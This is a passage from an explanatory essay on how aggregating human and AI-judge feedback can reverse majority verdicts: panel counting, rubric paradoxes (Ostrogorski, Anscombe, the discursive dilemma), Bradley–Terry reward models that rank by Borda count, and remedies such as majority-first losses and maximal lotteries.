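| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | about 16% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 13.2% | about 7% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 13.2% | about 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 10.2% | practically zero |

With 51 panels, even a modest lean towards one option removes most of the risk of a reversal. At p = 0.2, the favoured option has a 60% chance of winning each panel and is unlikely to lose more than half of them.

With three panels, a small lean slightly raises the chance of a reversal. Feix and colleagues show that this chance is (1 + 3p² − 8p³)/8 for p up to one third. It rises from 12.5% at p = 0 to a peak of 13.3% at p = ¼, and is still 13.0% at p = ⅓. Above one third, the formula is (1 + 9p − 21p² + 11p³)/16, which falls to zero at p = 1, where every panel votes the same way.

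This happens because a lean makes the favoured option waste votes. With a lean of 2.5 points and a spread of 10, it can get as much as 62.5% of the vote in a panel it wins, but never less than 42.5% in one it loses. It can therefore win one panel by a large margin and narrowly lose the other two. Of the 13.3% risk at the peak, 10.6 points come from cases in which the favoured option wins the pooled vote but loses two of the three panels.

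Feix and colleagues also tried a model that tilts the panels towards one side but still lets support range from 0% to 100%. Even with average support at 55%, the risk of a reversal fell only slowly as they added panels. They considered this version unrealistic for American states because it leaves too many of them almost unanimous.

### Election records

Among the ten closest American presidential elections between 1824 and 2000, Feix and colleagues count three reversals, in 1876, 1888 and 2000. Their coin-toss and uniform-share models predict about two. The fit is reasonable, but ten elections are weak evidence, since three reversals in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The models also assume panels of equal size, while American states differ enormously in size.

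Reversals are rarer when all elections are included. Adding 1824 and 2016 brings the total to five in the 51 presidential elections since 1824, or about 10%. Feix and colleagues observed that when a candidate gets more than 52% of the popular vote, the count by states usually exaggerates the win instead of reversing it.

French local elections provide a much larger sample. Each department has a council, each canton elects one councillor, and half the seats come up for election every three years. *Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox* (Lahrach and Merlin, 2010) examined seven rounds of these elections in 93 departments between 1985 and 2004, 651 cases in all, looking for those where the left or the right won more votes but fewer seats.

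Counting reversals was complicated because the elections have two rounds and often more than two parties. In Vaucluse in 2004, the left won nine of the 12 seats with 43% of the votes, while the right had 57%. But 25 percentage points of the right's share went to the far right, and the reversal disappears if the far right counts as a separate party. Lahrach and Merlin therefore tried four ways of adding up the votes. Reversals occurred in 7% to 10% of cases, or 9% to 14% if a coin toss settles ties in seats. Where the two sides were within ten percentage points of each other, the rate was 23% to 29%.

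Lahrach and Merlin used simulations as a benchmark, giving the cantons random, unequal populations but one seat each. The risk of a reversal settles at around 25% for coin tosses and slightly below 30% for uniform shares, compared with 20.6% and 16.7% for panels of equal size. The French figures for close elections match this benchmark well, but they concede that the ten-point cutoff for a close election was arbitrary and that the match disappears with other cutoffs. The rate is 30% to 40% at five points and 15% to 22% at 20 points. The data support the claim that reversals concentrate in close votes more strongly than they support any one model.

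The French reversals also tended to favour the same side in a given year, a pattern that none of the models would produce because they treat reversals as independent. When Lahrach and Merlin counted only the votes of winning candidates, all six reversals in 2004 favoured the right, and six of the seven in 1985 favoured the left. They attribute this to popular incumbents who held their seats in years when their side was doing badly nationally.

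### Which assumptions suit panels of raters?

If a developer fills panels at random, the shared-lean model is the closest fit, because all the panels come from one pool of raters and each question has its own level of support in that pool. The model's main weakness is that it assumes every level of support is equally common. A developer who sends raters only borderline responses will see many more close votes. In the extreme case, where raters are evenly divided on every question, the coin-toss model applies.

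A developer who has the ballots can calculate the overall risk of a reversal by multiplying how often each pooled split occurs by the chance of a reversal at that split, then adding the results. Suppose 25 raters sit in five random panels, 10% of questions split 13–12, another 10% split 14–11, and the rest are too lopsided for the panels to overturn. The panels would be expected to reverse the majority on 0.1 × 35.3% + 0.1 × 13.7%, or about 5%, of all questions.

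Random dealing is a poor guide when developers group raters by country or profession, since members of a group may vote alike. The lean-and-spread model fits this case better. A developer can estimate the spread on a question as √3 times the standard deviation of the panels' levels of support, though some of that spread will be chance. On an evenly divided question, random panels of 25 have a spread of about 17 percentage points, and random panels of 400 have one of about 4. Only spread beyond these chance levels reflects real differences between groups, and developers would need feedback data to measure how large those differences are.

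The risk of a reversal depends heavily on the number of panels. An American election averages over about 50 states, so a lean of a few points usually decides it. An AI pipeline with three groups of raters has far less averaging. By the formula for three panels, the lean must reach about seven tenths of the spread before the risk falls below 5%. If support in each group can differ from the average by up to 10 points either way, average support must reach about 57%.

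The uniform-share model with unrelated panels is the hardest to justify for raters. It would suit only a question on which the panels' opinions are unrelated, and people who read the same response usually judge it in at least partly similar ways.

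## Can a rubric reverse the evaluators' overall verdict?

A rubric can reverse a majority even when all the evaluators sit on one panel. The evaluators decide each criterion by majority vote, and those verdicts determine the outcome, as the panels' verdicts did in the earlier examples.

Suppose five evaluators mark a response on three criteria, and each would pass it overall if it met at least two of them.

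| | Criterion A | Criterion B | Criterion C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Evaluator 2 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Evaluator 3 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Evaluator 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Evaluator 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Majority | pass, 3–2 | pass, 3–2 | pass, 3–2 | fail, 3–2 |

Using the same marks, the response passes every criterion if a developer counts criterion by criterion, but fails by three to two if the developer counts the evaluators' overall verdicts. This happens because evaluators 1, 2 and 3 each find two faults but disagree about which two, so no single criterion gets enough objections to fail.

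This is Ostrogorski's paradox. *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (Kelly, 1989) traces the name to the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt, who published a version of the paradox in 1976. They named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had argued that mixing many issues in a single contest causes all kinds of problems. The marks are the same as in Miller's grid of five districts, with evaluators replacing the districts, so the arithmetic is the same as in the referendum paradox.

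Deciding each criterion by majority vote and then counting the criteria can reverse even a unanimous verdict. Suppose three evaluators judge a response on five criteria, A to E. All three accept D and E, and each also accepts a different one of A, B and C. Every evaluator has accepted three of the five criteria and so passes the response. But A, B and C each fail by two votes to one, so the response fails by three criteria to two.

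### Anscombe's paradox and how often the counts conflict

The opening table also contains Anscombe's paradox, because a majority of the evaluators (1, 2 and 3) are each outvoted on two of the three criteria. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described it in 1976, the same year that Rae and Daudt published theirs.

The two paradoxes can also occur separately. The unanimous example shows only Ostrogorski's paradox, since the overall verdict is reversed even though each evaluator loses on just one criterion of five. Nurmi takes an example from Wagner that shows only Anscombe's. In it, three of five voters disagree with two of the three decisions, but both orders of counting end in "yes". Ostrogorski's paradox matters most to a developer who uses only the final pass or fail. If the developer uses the separate verdicts, for instance to train a model on each criterion, Anscombe's matters more,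 because when it occurs most evaluators disagree with most of those verdicts.

If every mark were a coin toss, all 32,768 ways of filling a grid of five evaluators and three criteria would be equally likely, and we can count the conflicts exactly.

| | Grids | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two counts give opposite overall verdicts | 5,880 | 17.9% |
| Most evaluators lose on most criteria | 480 | 1.5% |
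| All three criteria go one way and most evaluators the other | 120 | 0.4% |

The opening table, where one side wins every criterion, is therefore a rare case of a fairly common conflict. Published estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different rows of this table. Kelly drew 100,000 random grids and found the paradox in 1.5% of them. Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité*, suggest that Kelly had actually estimated Anscombe's paradox, and the exact count supports them. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* finds that the strict version, in which the criteria are unanimous, always has a probability below 2% with three issues and a large electorate.

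Mbih and Valeu's model instead treats every possible tally of the eight patterns of marks as equally likely. With three criteria and many voters, the two counts conflict 17.2% of the time, Anscombe's paradox occurs 3.1% of the time, and both occur together 0.8% of the time. In their simulations with odd numbers of criteria, Anscombe's paradox becomes rarer as criteria are added to the rubric, but the two counts conflict more often, and they conjecture that the frequency of conflicts approaches 27% or 28%. Real marks are less evenly balanced than either model assumes, so these figures are probably too high for most rubrics.

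### The discursive dilemma

So far each evaluator has passed a response that meets most of the criteria. Many rubrics require a response to meet all of them. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which everyone agrees that an AI system should give an output if and only if the output is both safe and helpful.

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | no | no |
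| Evaluator 2 | no | yes | no |
| Evaluator 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority finds the output safe and a majority finds it helpful, yet a majority also says the system should not give it. Each evaluator is consistent, but the three majority verdicts together contradict the rule that every evaluator accepts. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, traces it to legal scholarship of the 1980s and describes a court that finds by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable.

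Grandi proves that majority voting on each question is always consistent if the rules connecting the questions can be written as statements about at most two questions each, and can be inconsistent otherwise. "Any output we give must be safe" can't cause an inconsistency, because if most evaluators want to give the output, they must also think it safe. "Any output that is safe and helpful must be given" connects three questions, and it can cause an inconsistency because the majority for "safe" and the majority for "helpful" may have only one evaluator in common, as they do here.

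When a response has to meet every criterion, counting votes by criterion can err only by passing a response that most evaluators would fail. If most evaluators pass a response on everything, each criterion has a majority too. But each criterion can have a majority even when few or no evaluators would pass the response as a whole. If 90% of evaluators pass a response on each of ten criteria, for example, every evaluator may still have found one fault. To be sure that most evaluators pass the response on all k criteria, a developer needs a majority of more than 1 − 1/(2k) on each: 75% for two criteria, 83% for three and 95% for ten. For a safety checklist, this error is worse than the opposite one because it can release outputs that most evaluators would have withheld.

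Changing the voting rule does not easily solve this problem. *Classification aggregation* (2026) restates a known impossibility result for questions connected in this way. If a panel decides each question separately, respects unanimous answers and is never inconsistent, its rule must be an oligarchy. Under an oligarchy, the answer is "yes" only when every member of some fixed group says "yes". The group could be the whole panel, which gives each evaluator a veto on every criterion, or a single evaluator, whose marks decide everything.

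### What the safeguards cost

The best-known protection against Anscombe's paradox is Wagner's rule of three-quarters. If at least three-quarters of the evaluators support the verdict on each criterion, at most half of them can be outvoted on more than half the criteria. Otherwise, more than a quarter of all votes would be on the losing side, and the three-quarters condition allows at most a quarter. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, point out that the majorities only have to average three-quarters across the criteria.

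Wagner's general form replaces three-quarters with 1 − αβ. Majorities of that size ensure that at most a share β of the evaluators lose on more than a share α of the criteria. For example, a developer who wants at most a tenth of the evaluators to lose on more than half the criteria needs majorities of at least 95%.

A three-quarters majority is hard to reach on every criterion, since a panel of five would need four matching votes on each. If 80% of the pool would pass each of three criteria, and the marks are independent, about 59% of responses would have at least one criterion on which neither pass nor fail got four votes. It is easier to reach three-quarters on average across the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 2,793 criterion verdicts and finds that they agree on 78.5%. If the members of a larger panel agreed with each other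 that often, the average majority would be at least 78.5%, so Anscombe's paradox should be uncommon, though the average for individual responses could still fall below three-quarters.

Laffond and Lainé, as summarised by Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, found that the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of evaluators differs on less than about 41.4% (√2 − 1) of the criteria. With ten criteria, no pair may differ on more than four. This is easy to check, but a single unusual evaluator is enough to violate the condition.

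Neither condition protects the overall verdict. The unanimous example meets both, since the average majority is 80% and any two evaluators differ on only 40% of the criteria, yet the rubric reverses a three-to-nothing vote. A reversal can happen even when every criterion has a majority of at least 80%. If five evaluators all accept the same four of nine criteria, and each also accepts a different one of the other five, then every evaluator passes the response because they accept five of the nine criteria. The rubric fails it by five criteria to four, because four of the five evaluators reject each of those other five criteria.

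Deb and Kelsey (1987), in *On constructing a generalized Ostrogorski paradox*, give a condition that does concern the overall verdict. Suppose a share η of the evaluators pass a response, each accepting at least a share κ of the criteria, yet half the criteria fail. Even if these evaluators accept every criterion that passes, they must each accept a share 2κ − 1 of those that fail. The failing criteria therefore receive at least η(2κ − 1) of the votes on average, which must be less than a half. A reversal is possible only if η < 1/(4κ − 2). (Nurmi's summary attaches η to the vote on each issue, but the formula follows from this reading.)

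| Share of criteria each passing evaluator must accept | Share of evaluators needed to rule out a reversal |
|---|---|
| Less than 75% | no share is enough in general |
| 75% | 100% |
| 87.5% | 67% |
| 90% | 62.5% |

The condition protects only a verdict of "pass". If evaluators must accept nearly all the criteria to pass a response, the criterion count can less easily overturn an overall pass, but the discursive dilemma returns, in which every criterion passes and most evaluators still fail the response. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* extends Deb and Kelsey's result from yes-or-no marks to ordered grades, so using a five-point scale does not remove the problem if the developer still rounds the results in stages.

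A rubric cannot reverse the evaluators' overall verdict if each criterion is a stricter version of the one before. Each evaluator then accepts every criterion up to some point and rejects the rest. With an odd number of criteria, an evaluator who accepts more than half must accept the middle one, so counting by evaluator and counting by criterion both give the same result as a vote on the middle criterion. This is a simple case of the single-switch condition in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025). A computer can check that condition in time proportional to the size of the grid. But most rubrics combine different qualities, such as accuracy and tone, and their criteria would rarely form such a sequence.

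Baharav and colleagues also study criteria of unequal importance. If all the evaluators use the same weights, some list of verdicts always has at least as many evaluators for it as against it and matches the criterion majorities on more than half the total weight. But if the panel uses even two different sets of weights, every list with that much support can disagree almost entirely with the criterion majorities. Wagner's rule holds in both cases if the weighted average of the majorities is at least three-quarters.

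A compromise list may still conflict with the evaluators' overall verdict. In the opening table, changing criterion C from "pass" to "fail" produces a list that four of the five evaluators mostly agree with. The response still passes by two criteria to one, although three of the five would fail it.

### How AI judges combine criteria

Developers who use AI judges usually add up scores instead of taking majorities of majorities. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes a judge marking each criterion 1 or 0, with the response's score calculated as a weighted sum, typically with equal weights. If everyone uses the same weights and nobody rounds along the way, the order of counting doesn't matter. In the opening table, the score is 60% whether one averages over criteria or evaluators first. Averaging also cannot reverse a unanimous panel, because if every evaluator's score is above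 the pass mark, the average is too. It can still contradict a majority. With a pass mark of 50%, the response in the table passes at 60%, although three of the five evaluators gave it 33%.

Order matters again if a pipeline takes medians. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three judges' scores so that, as in a majority vote, one unusually harsh or lenient judge cannot move the result far. Its developers compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of scores. Using the mean instead would have moved more than half the scores by over 0.05 on the two parts of the rubric that call for the most professional judgment.

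Weights can be equal, set by experts, assigned by a language model, or derived by comparing the importance of criteria two at a time (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026). It is unclear how much the choice improves accuracy. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the judgments on each criterion fixed, changed only the weights and how the criteria were grouped, and found no consistent gain. The choice can still change the verdict on many individual responses, because two rules can be right equally often and disagree about which responses are better.

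*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from a more explicit structure. Its system turns a rubric into a fixed program before receiving any response, and the program can include gates, such as a cap on the score of any response with a safety failure. On four datasets, the system exactly matched reference scores more often than a standard judging method did, by 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points. It also did better than weighted averaging. No choice of weights can fully reproduce a gate, which may explain part of the difference from *From Structure to Validity*.

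### When the rubric does not determine a winner

Many rubrics list criteria without stating how to trade them off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about getting to a campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost, while answer B is short and picks one option. Each meets a different two of the four criteria. If the criteria that A meets are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, but if the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both sets of weights, so it does not determine which answer wins.

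Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test what AI judges do in such cases. It contains 4,200 pairs of responses marked on five yes-or-no criteria. In 1,345 pairs, each response was better on at least one criterion. In the main experiment, judges saw only which response was better on each criterion, so they could not misread the text. The researchers told them to declare these conflicts undetermined and explicitly banned majority voting among criteria.

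Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled every pair that had no conflict. But they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts, depending on the model. Some of these choices depended on which response came first, so Pan and colleagues swapped the order and kept the 577 cases where a model chose the same response both times. In every one, the model had chosen the response that was better on more criteria, as the banned rule would.

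Models that reasoned before answering almost stopped breaking the rule, with two violations in 9,720 judgments. However, reasoning could not supply a trade-off that the rubric had left out. When the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses and the instructions did not say how to handle conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it did not state its assumption. It named no winners when the instructions included the explicit rule for conflicts.

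The proposed remedy, "identified-first evaluation", starts with the range of weights the rubric allows. A program calculates the largest and smallest gap between the two responses over that range, and names a winner only if the gap always has the same sign. In the campus example, the gap runs from −0.4 to +0.4, so there is no winner. Anyone who needs a winner must add a trade-off and record it. Finally, the developer checks the results against human verdicts.

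Pan and colleagues tested rules for combining criteria on HUMAINE, a set of human comparisons with four criteria and an overall choice. A rule that picks a winner only when no criterion favors the other option settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. It contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9% of the settled cases where that person had one. Allowing each criterion a weight between 20% and 40% settled another 2.5%, but the contradiction rate for these was 3.9%. In all of these additional cases, three criteria favored one option and the fourth favored the other. The fourth criterion was trust, ethics and safety in 238 of them, and a variant that let this criterion weigh up to 55% left those cases undecided.

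### Counting reasons or counting verdicts

The main argument for counting by criterion is that other people can check the reasons. An auditor can check whether an answer mentions the cost of a bus, and correcting one mark does not require asking the whole panel again. To make this possible, Chen and colleagues' system records each step from the marks to the final score. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a training method along similar lines, in which people justify their rankings by choosing principles from a fixed menu. The AI system learns to rate responses on each principle separately and then combine the ratings, in effect treating each principle as a voter.

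This argument depends on the marks being accurate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a test on coding tasks in which the same judge voted repeatedly on each criterion. The judge was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria. On those, taking a majority of five votes lowered accuracy from 10.5% for a single vote to 4.4%. An auditor would see a clear verdict on such a criterion, with no sign that it was unreliable.

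Counting overall verdicts preserves the trade-offs that evaluators make, including ones the rubric omits. An evaluator may treat one serious error as decisive, or notice a fault that no criterion covers. Pan and colleagues offer some evidence that such verdicts are hard to reconstruct from judgments on individual criteria. They used up to four earlier choices by each of 80 raters to narrow down that rater's weights, then used the weights to predict further choices. The weights yielded predictions for 110 further comparisons. The rater had a clear overall preference in 106 of these, and 16 of those 106 predictions (15%) were wrong.

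A rater's own marks predict that rater's overall choice much better than other people's marks do. In the same data, Pan and colleagues took 2,707 comparisons in which the criteria clearly favored one response. Predictions from a rater's own marks contradicted that rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% for predictions from the average of three other raters' marks. Much of this difference is probably ordinary disagreement between people, but it means that a verdict based on a panel's marks can appear well reasoned and still differ from what many of its members concluded.

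The choice between the two counts depends on what the evaluators disagree about. If they accept the same rule for combining criteria and differ only on facts, as in the "safe and helpful" example, the marks show which criteria are in dispute, and further checking might resolve the disagreement. Until then, a developer who wants to avoid releasing unsafe outputs has reason to follow the overall vote, because under an all-criteria rule the criterion count is more lenient whenever the two differ. If the evaluators weigh the criteria differently, as people do when they trade detail against brevity, further checking won't settle the disagreement, and a criterion count replaces their priorities with the rubric writer's.

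## Does a reward model trained on the votes keep the majority's choice?

A reward model can overturn a majority even when the developer pools every vote and uses no panels or rubric. It gives each response a single score based on how often raters preferred it to the other responses, and the highest-scoring response may not be the one most raters would choose.

### How comparisons become scores

The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

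P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores make the choice 50–50, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the formula as a model of noise, in which every response has a true score and raters perceive it with random error. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))) over all comparisons.

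If raters compare every pair equally often, the formula with the best-fitting scores predicts as many wins for each response as that response actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by total wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this ranking is the Borda count.

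Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Each of the five compares all three pairs.

| | Votes | Share for the first response | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 3–2 | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 5–0 | 100% | 82% |

A beats both rivals and is the first choice of three raters out of five. But B has seven wins in total, while A has six and C has two. The model therefore scores B highest, at 1.55 points above C, and A second, at 1.24 points above C. It predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, although 60% choose A.

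No set of three scores can reproduce shares of 60%, 60% and 100%, so the model can only approximate them, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score above A's. If the votes followed the formula exactly, the higher-scoring response in every pair would also have the majority, and no reversal could occur.

A loses because the reward model's scores depend on the margins, so B's 5–0 win raises B's score more than A's 3–2 win raises A's. In panel counting, the nine raters' majority lost because the panels discarded their margins. The reward model's reversal also requires at least three responses, since with only two, the one with more votes always gets the higher score.

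A majority much larger than three in five can be reversed. Suppose a share p of the raters put A first and B second among m responses, and the rest put B first and A last. B then has more wins than A whenever p is below (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds for three responses, three quarters for four and eight ninths for nine. So adding weak responses can change the winner. If four of five raters prefer A, then A wins when only A and B are compared, but B wins by 21 to 20 when four weaker responses are added. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that adding near-copies of an existing response can have this effect.

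The result also depends on which pairs the raters compare. If the developer in the five-rater case never asked anyone to compare B with C, the model would put A ahead of both by 0.41 points. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, warns that annotation pipelines may oversample some kinds of response, such as longer or more controversial ones, and so unintentionally change the voting rule. The chapter derives a similar link to the Borda count for direct preference optimization, which trains the AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. With that method, the result depends on how often a response would beat others drawn from the original model.

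There is a case for B as the winner, since nobody ranks it below second and two raters rank A last. The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable options like this, but it is a poor measure of how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the trained model gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who badly want information about Pell Grants, a form of American student aid.

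### Ge and colleagues' theorem

When every rater prefers one response to another, the Borda count at least ranks the preferred response higher, because it must have more wins. A reward model with limited flexibility can fail to rank it higher even then.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. This would describe a reward model in which the developer freezes the network and trains only its last layer. They set two conditions:

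- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one response to another, it must score higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, and some weighted sum can produce that ranking, the model must produce it.

They prove that a broad class of training losses fails both, even when raters compare every pair equally often. The class includes the Bradley–Terry loss and most other convex losses in common use.

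Their counterexample uses two features, with values (2, 1) for response a, (1, 1) for b and (0, 0) for c. A majority ranks the responses a, b, c, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The scores that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss put b halfway between a and c. Both features rise by 1 from c to b, but only the first rises from b to a, so the two steps in score can be equal only if the second feature has zero weight.

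Each response now gets a near-copy, and the copy of c has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Everyone prefers this copy to c, the majority because they value the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first. The model's reward rises with the first feature and barely depends on the second, so the model ranks the copy below c. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect parameter value in the published proof, but say the result still holds once the value is corrected.

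In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) attribute the failure to a limit on how far apart the scores can be overall. When raters disagree, each large score gap adds to the training loss, because some raters contradict it. The model therefore uses its limited gaps to fit the large differences between a, b and c, and gets the tiny difference between c and its copy wrong.

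More flexible models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that scores given by polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both conditions, and that neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width can violate the first. But the counterexamples need more responses as the model grows, from eight for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for one of degree 10. If a model can score each response freely, its scores rank them by Borda count, which respects unanimity but can overrule a majority. A large reward model that sees a handful of responses per prompt is probably closer to this case, so the five-rater reversal seems a more realistic worry than an overturned unanimous vote.

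### Settling each pair by majority first

Ge and colleagues also examine a loss that counts each pair once, in the direction the majority prefers, regardless of the majority's size, and prove that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Under this loss, A beats two rivals in the five-rater case, B beats one and C beats none, so A gets the highest score.

This procedure is tiered because the raters vote on each pair and only the majority verdicts are used to train the model. Discarding the vote margins preserves the majority's choice here, although it reversed that choice in the nine-rater case. It also makes a unanimous preference and a bare majority look the same in the training data. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule limited to majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality when scores are weighted sums of fixed features.

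To satisfy both conditions, they adapt the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals each one beats. Their version fills the ranking from the top. At each place it takes the response with the most majority wins among those that a weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. They describe their results as theoretical and did not aim to outperform existing RLHF methods.

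Nasipuri and colleagues tested a related idea on real feedback. Their method allows each response a small correction to its score during training, and penalises the underlying weighted sum for every unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels separately, the resulting model had 16.12% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry model with the same features, which is a useful reduction but leaves most of the violations.

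### Does one label per pair solve the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works well despite failing such basic conditions because developers rarely meet the cases where it fails, since collecting a second label for every comparison would double the cost of labelling. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses. Every win is then by one vote to nil, so a response's total wins equal the number of rivals it beats, and the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking. Under this assumption, they prove that a Bradley–Terry model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the top score to any response that beats all its rivals.

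The assumption plausibly describes some pipelines. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having one labeller rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. But their theorem covers less than it seems to, because each "majority" it protects consists of one rater.

Suppose the developer picks one of the five raters at random to label each pair. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. The model follows the labels in the first two cases, so it is more likely to score B highest than A, even though most of the raters prefer A. If one random rater ranked all three responses instead, A would come first 60% of the time.

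A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it treats a thousand similar prompts alike, with one label per pair on each, it in effect fits a thousand labels per pair. On average, A gets 1.2 wins per prompt and B gets 1.4, so the Borda reversal returns. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, so it does not rule this out.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between RLHF and majorities "largely incidental", since it depends on labelling costs. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair take the majority vote on each pair first, as in Ge and colleagues' modified loss. They show that this method satisfies Pareto optimality as well as the majority conditions if the model can score responses freely and every rater has ranked all the responses. They say its main limitation is that it requires far more labels.

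### Maximal lotteries

An AI system can give different answers on different occasions, so it does not have to choose a single winner. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose training it towards a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over possible responses. A random rater comparing a response drawn from the maximal lottery with one drawn from any other lottery will prefer the first at least half the time.

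When one response beats every rival, as A does, the maximal lottery always picks it. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so in Condorcet's cycle of three equal groups each has a one-third chance. If instead A beat B 6–3, B beat C 5–4 and C beat A 5–4, the lottery would pick C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each.

A developer can approximate such a lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, in which two versions of the model compete to produce the response raters would prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of this game is a maximal lottery if raters with no preference choose at random.

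They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with a prompt that asked for a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the same pattern of five rankings as above, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. The model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered "red", while the one trained with the lottery method almost always answered "blue", the majority's choice. When they removed green from the options, both methods produced "blue". With cyclic preferences, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, but standard RLHF gave green every time.

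The experiment confirms that the Borda reversal can persist through training and appear in the model's answers. However, it used invented raters and one-word answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it a central difficulty to estimate the preferences of real people, which vary with context.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that if three voters prefer one response and two prefer another, a fairer system would produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, instead of always producing the majority's choice. For larger sets of responses, they propose approximating this target by the share of raters who rank each response first. The five raters' ballots therefore lead to three different outcomes, depending on the training target.

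| Training target | What it uses | Result for the five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | Total wins | B scores highest |
| Majority-based loss | Number of rivals beaten | A scores highest |
| Maximal lottery | Margins between pairs | A every time |
| Matching first choices | Share ranking each response first | A 60%, B 40% |

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that standard RLHF has poor social choice guarantees but that it remains unclear what should replace it. One family of methods they analyse settles each decision by a separate vote. Under the assumptions of their model, this gives participants no reason to misreport their preferences.

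### Combining scores from separate groups

Federated RLHF reintroduces grouping, because the server trains the model on a combination of the groups' scores. Each group computes its scores with a small prediction model and its own survey data.

Srewa and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, the highest, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. Under the adaptive rule, a group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight. Once the groups' scores are similar enough, the server goes back to a plain average.

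The lowest-score rule can overrule a very large majority. Suppose ten equal groups choose between X and Y, and each reports the share of its members who prefer each option. X has 90% support in nine groups and 5% in the tenth, so the average favours X with 81.5%. But the lowest score for X is 5% and the lowest for Y is 10%, so the lowest-score rule picks Y. The highest-score rule also picks Y, by 95% to 90%. With two options, the lowest-score and highest-score rules always agree, because one option's lowest share is 100% minus the other's highest.

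Srewa and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, treating each country as one group. In one task the model predicted the share of people choosing each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers. They measured the average score across groups, the lowest group score, and a fairness index that equals 1 when all groups have the same score, even a low one.

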